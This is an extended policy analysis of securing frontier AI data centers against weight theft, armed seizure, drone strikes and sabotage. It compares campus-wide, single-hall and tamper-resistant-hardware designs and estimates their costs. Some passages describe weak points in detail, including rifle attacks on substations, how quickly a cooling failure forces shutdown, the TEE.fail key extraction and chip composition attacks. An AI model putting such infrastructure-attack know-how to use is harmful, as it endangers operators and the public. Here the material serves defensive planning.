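This defense is convincing against amateurs, professional opportunists and most criminal gangs (OC1 to OC3), and it also works against a technician who steals a drive on impulse. It is less convincing against a patient insider with time beside a running machine, because the machine is using the weights and the TEE.fail attack showed that cheap equipment can extract keys from some server processors.

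It isn't enough against a state's standard operations (OC4), which would also target the defenses inside the machine. In the Storm-0558 attack, which RAND cites, intruders obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge login credentials for Microsoft's Outlook service and get into accounts at dozens of organizations. That was a remote attack on email, not on a data center, but it shows that when many customers depend on the same system, one stolen secret can expose all of them.

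The tamper alarms have a similar weakness. Some of the software that raises Google's alarms runs on small management computers inside the servers, and the Foundation for American Innovation singles out such computers as a place where one compromise can spread across a cluster. An attacker who controlled these computers might be able to open a machine without setting off the alarm. Google reduces this risk by verifying that the management software started up safely, where the hardware allows it. This makes tampering harder but doesn't rule out an attack on software that is already running.

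RAND's requirement for four independent layers at SL4 addresses this danger. Google keeps the identities of its machines, services and employees in a single global system, which makes access easier to manage and revoke. But if the door locks, the tamper alarms and the approval of sensitive operations all rely on that system, RAND would count them as one layer. A customer worried about attacks by states should ask the provider which controls would still work if an attacker took over the identity system.

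## Choosing upgrades for an existing or planned facility

A control-by-control comparison produces a list of gaps. Planners should sort the fixes by the last date each is available at a reasonable price, rather than by the severity of the gap, because some fixes have deadlines. For example, an operator can ban phones from a data hall next month, but can't move the hall farther from the fence once the building is up.

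### Changes a running site can make

Guards, sweeps, device bans and two-person rules depend mainly on people and procedures. They suit a hall that is already running models because they can be introduced without shutting down machines or altering walls. The contract still has to allow them, and the provider may refuse if the hall has several customers.

The device ban should start before the first sweep, because otherwise someone could bring in a new transmitter after the searchers leave. Technicians still need laptops and test equipment, so the site has to supply these and keep them inside. The first sweep of an old hall needs to be more thorough than later ones, because a hidden device may have been there since construction.

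A large campus can easily staff two-person repairs, even though AI hardware breaks often. NIST warns in its July draft of failures that occur daily, sometimes hourly. At one failure an hour and half an hour per repair, a second person would add 12 hours of work a day. Urgency is a bigger obstacle than staffing. One failed machine can halt a training run that takes weeks, so managers will be tempted to send in one technician rather than wait for a second. NIST describes software that reduces this pressure. With "dynamic replay", the remaining machines recompute only the work that the failed machine lost, and training continues. The broken machine can then wait until two people are free, and they can repair several machines in one visit, which also reduces the number of trips into the hall.

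An operator can extend the same principle to encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a key so that no one person can use it alone, and requiring at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on the weights. RAND is concerned that some employees in technical operations or legal departments have emergency "break glass" access to sensitive information, sometimes including every relevant encryption key. A spy who recruited one of them could bypass most of the building's defenses remotely, and splitting the keys would close this gap.

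Security rules can slow research, and Thiergart takes this objection seriously. She thinks the strict compartments typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances take too long. The objection applies most to rules about which researchers may see which code, and much less to guards and phone bans in a data hall. Few researchers ever go there, which is a good reason to begin upgrades with the hall.

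### Rooms and doors that need rebuilding

A separate room or a new entrance takes longer because it changes the building. *Strategies to Upgrade or Retrofit Existing Data Center Security Systems*, an article from ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, cautions that older buildings can't always take an entirely new security system and that operators must integrate new equipment carefully to limit disruption. In an AI data hall, a new wall has to cross power cables, network links and coolant pipes. A pair of interlocking doors needs floor space that racks may already occupy.

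The work also brings builders with power tools close to the machines that hold the weights. The safest sequence is to move the weights elsewhere, build the room, sweep it and then bring the weights back. A developer with nowhere else to put them needs temporary barriers and a guard to watch the builders, and the work will probably go more slowly.

Small mistakes in the plans can make such projects much more expensive. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group for companies that sell security equipment, blames specifications that designers copy from other industries or from older data centers. It describes cameras that are mounted 18 feet up but expected to recognize faces, and misplaced control equipment that requires costly rework. Some multi-tenant sites end up with "reader farms", rows of badge readers side by side, because the tenants' systems don't work together. The association's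 members profit from better specifications, but a buyer can check the drawings for these faults before construction starts.

The association also reports that some perimeter systems don't work when the data center opens, so owners have to rely on temporary measures. On a campus that opens in stages, a developer can protect itself with a contract term that lets it keep its weights off the site until the fence sensors, cameras and entry doors have passed their tests.

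### Decisions to make before construction

Site selection has the earliest deadline. The Security Industry Association (2026) recommends involving security staff before a company buys land or signs a lease, so that the site can meet the required standards without excessive or unaffordable measures to compensate for its faults. It also advises them to consider current and future neighbors, because someone may later build next to the fence.

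The layout fixes how far a hall is from the fence, which matters for emissions, and from the guard post, which matters for alarm response. Shielding and extra guard posts can partly make up for a poor layout, but the owner pays for them for as long as the site operates.

Continuous enclosures and shielding have to be in the building plans because they include the floor. In a finished hall, racks already stand on the floor, and hundreds of pipes and cables may pass through the walls. To add a radio shield, the operator would have to empty the hall, disconnect the cooling and rebuild every opening. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want protection against emissions built in during construction as far as practicable.

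The deadline for AI accelerator chips is even less flexible. A chip's circuits are final at tapeout, when its designer sends the finished layout to the factory. If the design doesn't let the chip block the rest of the server from accessing its memory, no buyer can add that feature later. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to give chipmakers their requirements early in the design process, then test a sample of the delivered chips. The tests should confirm that the server can't read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

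A missing chip feature is nevertheless easier to recover from than a badly planned enclosure, which may last as long as the building. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, assumes AI chips last about four years, so one building will probably house several generations. A developer that fails to influence one generation can try again with the next.

Developers in a race may object that all this planning delays construction. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. This addresses concerns about cost better than concerns about delay. But getting power to a site often takes longer than constructing the buildings. IFP estimates that an efficient gas plant takes at least about three years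 to build, and a new transmission line takes ten on average. While a campus is waiting for electricity, its designers can plan the secure halls without delaying the opening. At a site that already has power, the planning does cause a delay, which the developer might limit by designing only some of the halls for SL5.

### Three places to draw the boundary

A developer also has to decide how large an area to secure. It could harden the whole campus or one data hall, or it could keep the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware and rely less on the building.

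**Hardening the whole campus** makes every data hall part of a Red Zone, with the same rules for walls, entry and devices. This protects checkpoints and research code along with the finished weights. It is the only one of these designs that covers a training run using all the machines on the campus.

It also covers the most people and equipment. If a 1.2-gigawatt campus has 10,000 racks and two people need 15 minutes to inspect each one, the weekly inspections RAND suggests would take 5,000 hours of work, or about 125 full-time staff. All of them would need to be trustworthy, and each would be another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.

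Thiergart says frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. Their city offices would also need Red Zones because those offices connect to the protected network.

Spending on the perimeter can also crowd out cheaper fixes. Attackers breached the US retailer Target by entering its network through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. RAND reports that national security experts consider such low-tech infrastructure full of weaknesses, and an AI campus has a lot of cooling equipment. Walls also would not have stopped the engineer who, by Thiergart's account, left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Such losses are so hard to prevent, according to RAND's 2026 study of research methods, because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people. A developer should therefore fix its contractors' network access and its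 emergency key access before it pays to shield thousands of racks.

An operator could **harden one hall as a Weight Enclave** and put only the machines that need the weights inside. A 500-rack hall would need six or seven full-time inspectors on the same assumptions, and far fewer people would have a reason to enter. The operator could empty and rebuild that hall while the rest of the campus kept working.

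The enclave makes research less convenient. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside it, so staff must test and sign every program before it runs there. They expect quick experiments to run elsewhere on the protected network. That network must also be inside Red Zones, so a developer that keeps the rest of its research in ordinary rooms would not meet the draft's requirements.

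A strict limit on outgoing data would also require staff to use the model differently. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers, or combining many results into one. The protected model could also output only a short experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out.

The main weakness of this design is its small size. At 72 GPUs per rack, 500 racks hold 36,000 GPUs, a twentieth of the example campus. That may be enough for studying or fine-tuning a finished model, but a developer that needs every hall to train the next one would have weights outside the enclave for the whole run. Some companies need more than one campus. NIST describes how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together. The draft bans direct links between enclaves at different facilities,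 so a developer would have to give up training across sites or protect it by other means.

The **tamper-resistant hardware** RAND proposes would hold the weights, run the model without releasing them, and erase them if someone opened the enclosure. A developer could in principle put these devices in a shared hall and worry much less about the provider's technicians. The design is therefore attractive for public services, which need copies of the weights in many buildings.

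RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and the hardware attacks it describes show how hard one would be to make. Skilled attackers can drill into a chip, dissolve its casing with acid, or freeze its memory so that the data survives a restart. They can also disturb the chip's clock or fire a laser at a transistor to make the chip skip a security check. An SL5 site would therefore still need guards to keep a state's attackers from having enough time to do this.

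The operator also has to choose whether to enclose each chip or the whole rack. A large model runs on many chips, so if each chip is enclosed separately, the links between them need encryption too, because the data they carry can reveal secrets. If the enclosure surrounds the whole rack, a technician who opens it to replace one cable may trigger the erasure. The operator would then have to reload the model after every repair, or leave faulty parts in place until enough had failed to justify opening the rack.

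Even a sealed device has to follow instructions, which an attacker who controls the server could misuse. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", which combine individually permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. They discuss two possible defenses. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Or engineers could merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, either alone or in combination. It isn't clear that either method will work for training and research, or that suitable chips will be ready in time.

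| Design | Protects best | Leaves exposed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | Large training runs, checkpoints and research code on site | Copies elsewhere; trusted staff; research knowledge | Shielding, screening and inspection at full scale |
| One hall | A finished model and research that needs its weights | Training runs too large for the hall; copies used for public service | Slower research; limited computing |
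| Tamper-resistant hardware | Weights on machines in buildings the developer doesn't control | Research methods; availability; flaws built into the device | No known device in 2024 |

For an existing campus, one hardened hall is the most practical choice because the operator can build it without rebuilding the rest of the campus. A developer planning a new campus should reserve separate buildings for enclaves inside a well-guarded perimeter. In either case, the developer should start talking to chipmakers, since those talks don't depend on the building.

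### What the classified clouds show

Hyperscalers have already built isolated facilities for the US government, and these are the best evidence of what they could build for an AI developer. Amazon opened a cloud region for Top Secret data in 2014, a region for Secret data in 2017 and a second Top Secret region in 2021. Microsoft announced in August 2021 that its Top Secret cloud was generally available, and said the facilities were accredited under ICD 705. Microsoft also runs a Secret cloud authorized at Impact Level 6, the baseline for the full SL5 standard.

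Amazon and Microsoft keep these regions off the public internet and separate from their commercial clouds. For the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, Google instead supplies hardware and software that run in a customer's or partner's building, with no connection to Google or the internet. The US government has authorized this service for Secret and Top Secret work. Because the building may belong to someone else, the authorization is weaker evidence that Google can build a secure campus.

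Staffing also differs from that of ordinary cloud services. Microsoft uses cleared US citizens to operate its classified clouds, and Amazon advertises jobs in its classified regions that require Top Secret clearances. Customers of Google's air-gapped service can choose Google, a partner or their own staff to operate it.

These services show that hyperscalers can separate a cloud from the internet, and that Amazon and Microsoft can staff one with cleared people and satisfy a government accreditor. They are weaker evidence about frontier training, because the companies don't publish the size of their classified regions and outsiders can't compare them with a campus of several hundred thousand GPUs. In November 2025, Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, with construction due to begin in 2026. It would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts,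 about the planned capacity of the Abilene campus, and offer both Nvidia's AI chips and Amazon's own. But that capacity would be spread across several regions, including GovCloud, which isn't for classified data.

Running a model is also easier to isolate than developing one, because the code can stay fixed. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model was static, meaning it could read users' files but didn't learn from them. Given how long that took, the SL5 Task Force's goal of a six-month switch looks ambitious unless developers finish most of the work beforehand.

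A developer can't simply move its training into one of these regions, which exist for government agencies and their contractors. If it copied the regions' staffing rules, it would lose many of its people. Thiergart says an extremely high proportion of AI companies' technical staff aren't US citizens, and some may be in positions that nobody else could fill. The construction methods should therefore transfer to a private campus more easily than the staffing rules.

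### What the policy proposals ask of government

Several proposals would have the US government pay for secure facilities, set standards for them or reward companies that build them. The most detailed proposal for buildings is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who was the lead author of RAND's 2024 study. The table separates the physical measures in each proposal from its more general security advice.

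| Proposal | Physical measures | General security measures | Role for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Study of new and existing sites; pilot facilities; full SL5 campuses; tamper-resistant chips | Safer software, staff screening, threat intelligence | Fund and own the campuses; share protected technology |
| IFP | Guarded shipments; checks on devices entering data centers; help with secure design | Existing standards for cloud services, software and access | Faster permits and energy finance in return for security commitments |
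| IAPS | Research on emissions attacks; trusted suppliers for cables, cooling and power equipment | Reports of security incidents; research on preventing weight theft | Write a standard, fund research, reduce dependence on Chinese parts |
| NIST draft | None for the building; protected hardware inside servers | Monitoring, repeated identity checks, human approval | NIST is writing the guidance itself |

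Nevo's plan for facilities has three steps. The Departments of Defense and Energy and CAISI, the government's AI standards center, would first study whether they could convert existing government or commercial sites, and what a new one would need. Defense or Energy would then support small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. After that, one of the two departments would lead construction of full SL5 campuses, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the campuses and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

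Building the pilots first makes sense because they would expose design faults before the government paid for a full campus. RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centers would suit the pilot stage well. Nevo also sees the pilots as emergency shelters for models found to be critical only after training. Moving a model into one can stop later thefts, but it can't recover weights that a spy copied while the model was being trained in an ordinary data hall.

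Nevo responds to the objection that security slows progress by saying that the country should create the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately. Developers could keep working normally while others developed the tools. This argument is persuasive for chip research and pilot sites, but less persuasive for a developer's own campus, because the option to shield a hall later is of little use unless someone designs the hall for shielding now.

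Nevo's hardware proposal could help with the tamper-resistant design. The US government has sometimes declined to share its protective technology because it is sensitive. Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of this technology, and to set up laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware. Developers can't do much about this themselves, so it is one of the clearer cases for government help.

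In 2025, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Companies would get faster permits and help with financing power plants, and in return would have to invest in security. IFP argues that a company that pays for strong security on its own risks falling behind its rivals, so the government should make strong security commercially worthwhile. Thiergart suggests similar rewards, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

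The best feature of this bargain is its timing, because companies need permits before they build, when they can still change the layout and the walls. But the commitments IFP describes cover supply chains, staff, hardware and networks, not the building, so a company could meet the standards on IFP's list without a shielded hall. IFP acknowledges that those standards are incomplete and wants defense and energy officials to help design secure data centers. Faster approval alone would leave companies less time to plan physical protections. For the bargain to produce an SL4 or SL5 building, the permit would have to require physical features such as separate rooms, shielding and distance from the fence.

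IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, pays more attention to equipment that arrives with a flaw. Even a perfect perimeter would not keep out a cable, cooling system or power unit that an attacker had tampered with before installation. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to map which parts come from China, then discourage their use. Changing suppliers could delay construction when equipment is scarce, and IAPS warns that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Inspecting equipment on delivery is useful in the meantime.

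IAPS also asks NIST to lead work on a security standard for AI data centers, starting with current best practice and rising in phases to protection against attacks by states. NIST's draft SP 800-239 is a step toward this, but it covers only the computing environment. Its most relevant advice for a builder is to include security from the beginning, along with tests and continuous monitoring that can show whether the controls work. The draft also notes that high-security sites can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves.

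NIST is too optimistic about confidential computing. Its draft presents the technology as a way to keep data isolated even from the data center's operators, but the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to the server can defeat some current versions. Public comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST may revise it. A developer choosing a site now can use the draft to plan the servers and networks, but will have to take building requirements from RAND's benchmarks, the draft SL5 standard and the government's SCIF specifications.

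## Defending against armed seizure, drones and sabotage

Separate rooms, device sweeps and shielding protect against thieves who want to stay unnoticed. An attacker who uses open force alerts the owner at once and may face police or troops, and a state that sends soldiers or missiles risks retaliation. But open force lets the attacker hold a building for hours or destroy it, which a spy can't do. Many such attackers want to stop the model from running, or to stop a rival from training the next one, rather than to get a copy.

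### Break-ins and takeovers

RAND lists two forcible attacks, armed break-in and military takeover. For the defender, they differ mainly in whether help will come. In a break-in, the attackers have to finish before the police arrive, so walls and guards are useful if they cause enough delay. The Chicago robbers held the night manager for two hours. In that time, a thief with access to unencrypted weights could have copied a 1-terabyte model seven times at 1 gigabyte per second.

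In a military takeover no help will come, because the attackers control the roads or the government. The New York Times reported that soldiers with rifles and wire cutters entered data centers during Myanmar's coup of February 2021 and ordered technicians to switch off the internet. They also cut cables without knowing what the cables carried. A two-person rule would have made little difference, since soldiers can threaten two technicians as easily as one. A developer protects itself against a takeover mainly through its choice of country.

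In peacetime, few governments would storm a foreign data center to steal a model, because bribing a technician is cheaper and easier to deny. War removes much of that restraint, and the 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf and Russia both happened during wars.

### Iranian strikes on AWS

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

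AWS at first mentioned only "objects" that had caused "fire and sparks" at one UAE site, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. On March 2, AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two buildings in the UAE and that another had landed close to the site in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires.

Two of AWS's three availability zones in the UAE went offline. An availability zone is one or more data centers that AWS keeps separate from the region's other zones, so that an accident in one shouldn't disable another. If three zones each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, all three would fail in the same month about once in a million months. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker has enough drones to target several zones, because the failures are no longer independent.

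Bahrain suffered more. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in late March, which AWS attributed to nearby drones without confirming direct damage. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that losing a second zone took the whole region offline in April. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand.

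Customers with copies elsewhere did much better. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that AWS had told them in March to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". AWS said most customers in both countries had moved before the losses became permanent. None of these reports mentions stolen data.

The UAE has since begun revising its plans for AI data centers, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one idea under consideration is to put them underground. That would protect the servers, but their heat would still have to escape through equipment at the surface.

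### Ukrainian strikes on Russian AI

Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers in October 2026 appear to have been aimed at AI development. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes three strikes within a week on data centers belonging to Yandex. A fourth strike, on October 14, hit a site at Balakovo owned by Sberbank. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's two leading AI developers.

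A fire forced Yandex to suspend operations at its Sasovo site. Drones knocked parts of a 63-megawatt campus at Kaluga offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports another attack at Vladimir. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, and by October 14, Yandex had not said whether the machines survived. Replacing them could take a long time because sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy advanced chips.

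Sberbank reported that all its services were running normally. Some Russian commentators concluded that it had protected its buildings better than Yandex, whose taxi and food delivery businesses had reported disruptions. The comparison is weak because it rests on Sberbank's own statement, and because the supercomputer planned for Balakovo wasn't due to start operating until 2027.

Ukraine's motive is its war with Russia, whereas Thiergart foresaw sabotage motivated by a race to build a model. A frontier campus could therefore become a target in a war that has little to do with AI.

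### Shutting down a Red Zone from outside

None of these attackers had to enter a server hall. The hall depends on equipment outside it, and rules against theft barely cover that equipment. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), former White House cyber official Anthony Ferrante warns that people overlook the systems for cooling, fire suppression and access control. An attacker who compromised these systems could shut down every computer in the building.

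**Power** arrives through a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. In April 2013, attackers cut fiber-optic cables near the Metcalf substation in California, then fired rifles at it from outside the fence. The bullets damaged 17 transformers, which leaked cooling oil and overheated. Repairs took almost a month, but the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, which a campus with only one substation could not do.

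**Backup generators** can't replace the grid for long at this scale. They burn about a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 1.2-gigawatt campus at full load would need roughly 7 million liters a day, or about 200 tanker trucks. A campus with its own gas power station is similarly vulnerable if all its fuel comes through one pipeline.

A cooling failure leaves even less time. Suppose a cooling loop holds 200 liters of water per 100-kilowatt rack. If the chillers stop and the servers keep running, the water warms by about 7 degrees Celsius a minute. The operator would have to shut the servers down within minutes, even if the power supply was intact.

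**Fiber routes** carry the model's answers to users and often the alarms and video that a remote security team relies on. Two cables from different companies may run through the same trench, where one excavator could cut both.

Such attacks could take a Red Zone offline even if its walls and doors stayed intact. An attack outside can also affect the servers indirectly. In the UAE, for example, fire suppression brought water into the buildings.

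The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends multiple independent utility feeds, backup power and plans for switching to other sites almost immediately. Some operators are building their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government. That lets them control the fence around the transformers, but they still depend on power lines and plants outside it. Visner (2026), who chairs an organization that shares information about threats to space systems, told Congress that the power grid also relies on satellites for timing.

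### What Congress heard

Visner was one of four witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on April 29, 2026. Another witness, retired rear admiral Montgomery (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warned that Russia and China were watching Iran's strikes. He thought both countries were more likely to launch cyberattacks than missiles against the US homeland, though both are expanding their missile forces. He also cited an accidental AWS outage in October 2025 that lasted less than a day but disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies. He argued that deliberate sabotage would have caused a longer and more harmful outage.

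The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that current policy is unclear about which federal agency should lead the response to an attack on a data center. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that three witnesses favored some form of separate status for data centers among critical infrastructure sectors. The fourth, Scott Algeier, took no position but said data centers were already part of the government's discussions with industry.

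American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and proposes federal physical security baselines as well as a separate sector. The baselines would probably matter more because they could require protections such as a second power feed or a guarded substation, whereas the benefit of a new sector is that owners would know whom to call. In April, Bloomberg Government found no sign that the administration wanted new security rules for data centers. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had been studying how a data center failure might spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted that work.

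### The comparison with nuclear plants

Some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry want data center security to be closer to that of nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells US plants what attacker to prepare for, which it calls the design basis threat. The public version describes well-trained, armed attackers who may come in several teams, with a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret.

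Nuclear plants must have armed guards who can stop that attacker. Under the rules in force in 2025, the NRC tested the guards with a mock assault at least once every three years. That interval may change because the commission has been rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order.

Owners can't tell from RAND's SL5 rule on armed guards whether they need five guards or fifty. Defining the attacker they should prepare for would make the rule easier to apply. Each owner currently decides this for itself, and a government definition would give owners and inspectors a common measure.

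The comparison with nuclear plants works less well for sabotage. Nuclear guards protect a fairly compact set of equipment to prevent a release of radiation, so they have succeeded even if an attack forces the reactor into a safe shutdown, whereas shutting down a data center is the saboteur's goal. The nuclear model therefore suits protecting weights inside one hardened hall better than protecting a service that depends on chillers and transformers spread over hundreds of acres.

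It would be odd to expect a data center company to defend against military attacks that nuclear plant owners don't have to defend against. NRC regulations exempt those owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, and the commission leaves active defense against air attack to the military and other federal agencies.

### What owners may do about drones

A US data center owner has few lawful ways to stop a drone flying over the chillers. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime. The Communications Act prohibits jamming a drone's radio link, and taking control of the drone can violate wiretapping and computer intrusion laws.

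Congress has exempted certain federal agencies from these restrictions. In December 2025, it passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act extended similar powers to state and local police who complete federal training, but not to private companies or their guards.

Detecting drones is easier. In 2020, four federal agencies advised that radar, cameras and microphones are less likely to break surveillance laws than equipment that intercepts the signals between a drone and its operator. An owner can also put screens or netting over exposed equipment, send guards to look for the operator, and arrange in advance for trained police to respond. The police would need to be close by, since a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 2 kilometers in 72 seconds.

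### What only a state can do

These legal limits matter most for small drones. Permission to shoot would not help companies much against military weapons, because they have no air defense. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet.

| Threat | What an owner can do | What takes a government |
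|---|---|---|
| Armed break-in | Detect it early, delay the attackers, erase keys | Retake the building; pursue the attackers |
| Takeover by the host country's army | Choose another country; hold keys abroad | Apply diplomatic or military pressure |
| Small drone | Detect it; cover exposed equipment | Jam it, seize control of it or shoot it down |
| Military drone or missile | Spread sites out; keep distant copies | Air defense; threat of retaliation |
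| Sabotage of power, cooling or fiber | Separate routes; spare parts; guards | Protect the wider grid; gather intelligence |

A government may also push owners to do more. In August 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. Two months later, after the strikes on Yandex, Russia's digital ministry was discussing with the military how to protect data centers.

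Keeping a copy of the model far away is the most useful step an owner can take alone. A terabyte costs little to store, and distant backups would have prevented the permanent losses in Bahrain. But the backup site needs the same security level as the main one, and the developer should hold the decryption key somewhere else.

Spare computing power is much harder to arrange. American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so a second gigawatt campus is unlikely to be idle. After a strike, a developer might still have its model but lose the ability to train the next one. It might also struggle to move its public service to another site, because companies have had few opportunities to practice switching.

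### Does erasing the keys make seizure pointless?

If every stored copy of the weights in a data hall is encrypted and the key has been erased, intruders who capture the hall cannot use the weights. An owner might conclude that a key-erasure system could replace much of the guard force.

The argument for erasing the encryption keys during an attack is fairly strong when the threat is theft. A machine can erase a 256-bit key in a fraction of a second, while copying a large model takes minutes, so the outer defenses only have to delay the attackers until the alarm triggers the erasure. But the system also has to clear the unencrypted weights from the GPUs' memory. Cutting grid power won't do this if batteries keep the racks running, so the system has to cut power to the racks themselves.

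It is difficult to choose what should trigger key erasure. A technician held at gunpoint may not press the button, and an automatic system connected to the fence would erase the keys whenever an animal set off a sensor. Requiring two independent signals, such as a breach of the fence followed by a forced door at the hall, would reduce false alarms and still leave time to act.

The owner also needs a way to restore the key after a false alarm, and attackers can exploit that process. If the site manager can restore the key, the attackers will threaten the site manager. A safer design splits the spare key among, say, five people in different cities and requires any three of them to restore it. To protect against a takeover by the host government, at least three of the five must be abroad, so that the government can't get three shares by arresting the others. The government could also obtain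 a court order against erasing the keys, and an employee who erased them anyway might be committing a crime.

A well-prepared attacker could have an insider copy the encryption key or disable the alarm before the raid. The intruders would then need only the encrypted drives.

Erasing the keys doesn't protect a data center against sabotage. Iran and Ukraine put data centers out of action without needing a key, and erasing the keys also stops the service. Attackers who seize a building would also have its hardware and staff. Russia's difficulty in buying chips suggests that some governments might value the GPUs in a captured campus as much as the model, and the staff may know research methods that can't be erased.

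Key erasure is still worth installing because it costs little compared with a guard force and removes one of the main reasons to storm a building, but the substation needs guarding even with key erasure in place.

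## Cost and feasibility at a gigawatt campus

Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Planners therefore have no finished SL5 campus to take costs from, and have to estimate them from the prices of ordinary data centers, government secure rooms and staff.

### An ordinary campus

Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A campus also needs power for cooling and other overheads. If its total power is 1.2 times its server power, a one-gigawatt campus has about 833 megawatts for servers and costs roughly $37 billion.

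Other estimates vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a gigawatt with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin hardware to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At $35 billion, 1 percent of the capital cost is $350 million. The same security spending would be a smaller share of the cost of a more expensive campus.

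Dividing one gigawatt of facility power by an overhead factor of 1.2 and by 140 kilowatts per rack gives about 6,000 racks, or some 430,000 accelerators at 72 per rack. Foxconn's figure is 3,557 racks per gigawatt, because newer racks draw more power. A campus with that hardware would have 40 percent fewer racks to shield and inspect, but each would need more coolant.

The estimate also depends on these assumptions, which readers can replace with their own:

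| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power divided by server power | 1.2 | Epoch AI uses 1.14 in one model and about 1.3 in another |
| Power per rack | 140 kilowatts | Current Nvidia racks draw over 100 |
| Data hall floor per rack | 10 square meters | Allows for aisles, pumps and network equipment |
| Floor area of all the buildings | 300,000 square meters | A guess: five times the area of the halls |
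| Ordinary building cost, for pricing secure rooms | $500 per square foot | About twice a US Army example from 2012 |
| Shielded enclosure for one rack | $100,000 | A guess |
| One vetted employee | $200,000 a year | Pay, benefits, screening and training |
| Working year | 1,800 hours | Allows for leave and training |
| One repair | Two people for an hour | Includes entry, tools and paperwork |

### Guards

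Staffing one guard post around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours of work, or about five people. Suppose the campus has eight buildings with three posts each, plus 16 posts for the gates, patrols and control room. Those 40 posts need about 200 guards and cost $40 million a year, which is 0.1 percent of the campus's capital cost.

Some of this cost isn't extra, because a hyperscaler would guard the campus anyway. Forty posts may not be enough to stop an armed team, but doubling the force would add only $40 million a year, so the cost of guards is unlikely to decide whether a developer can afford SL5.

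### Secure rooms and shielding

Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the price of larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says that smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000 (about $5,400 and $10,800 per square meter). Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a similar range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot.

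These prices may be too low for a Weight Enclave. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, the usual ICD 705 design puts radio-blocking foil between layers of drywall, which can't achieve the 100-decibel reduction specified in NSA 94-106. Meeting that specification requires a shield on all six sides, with special doors, filters and pipe fittings.

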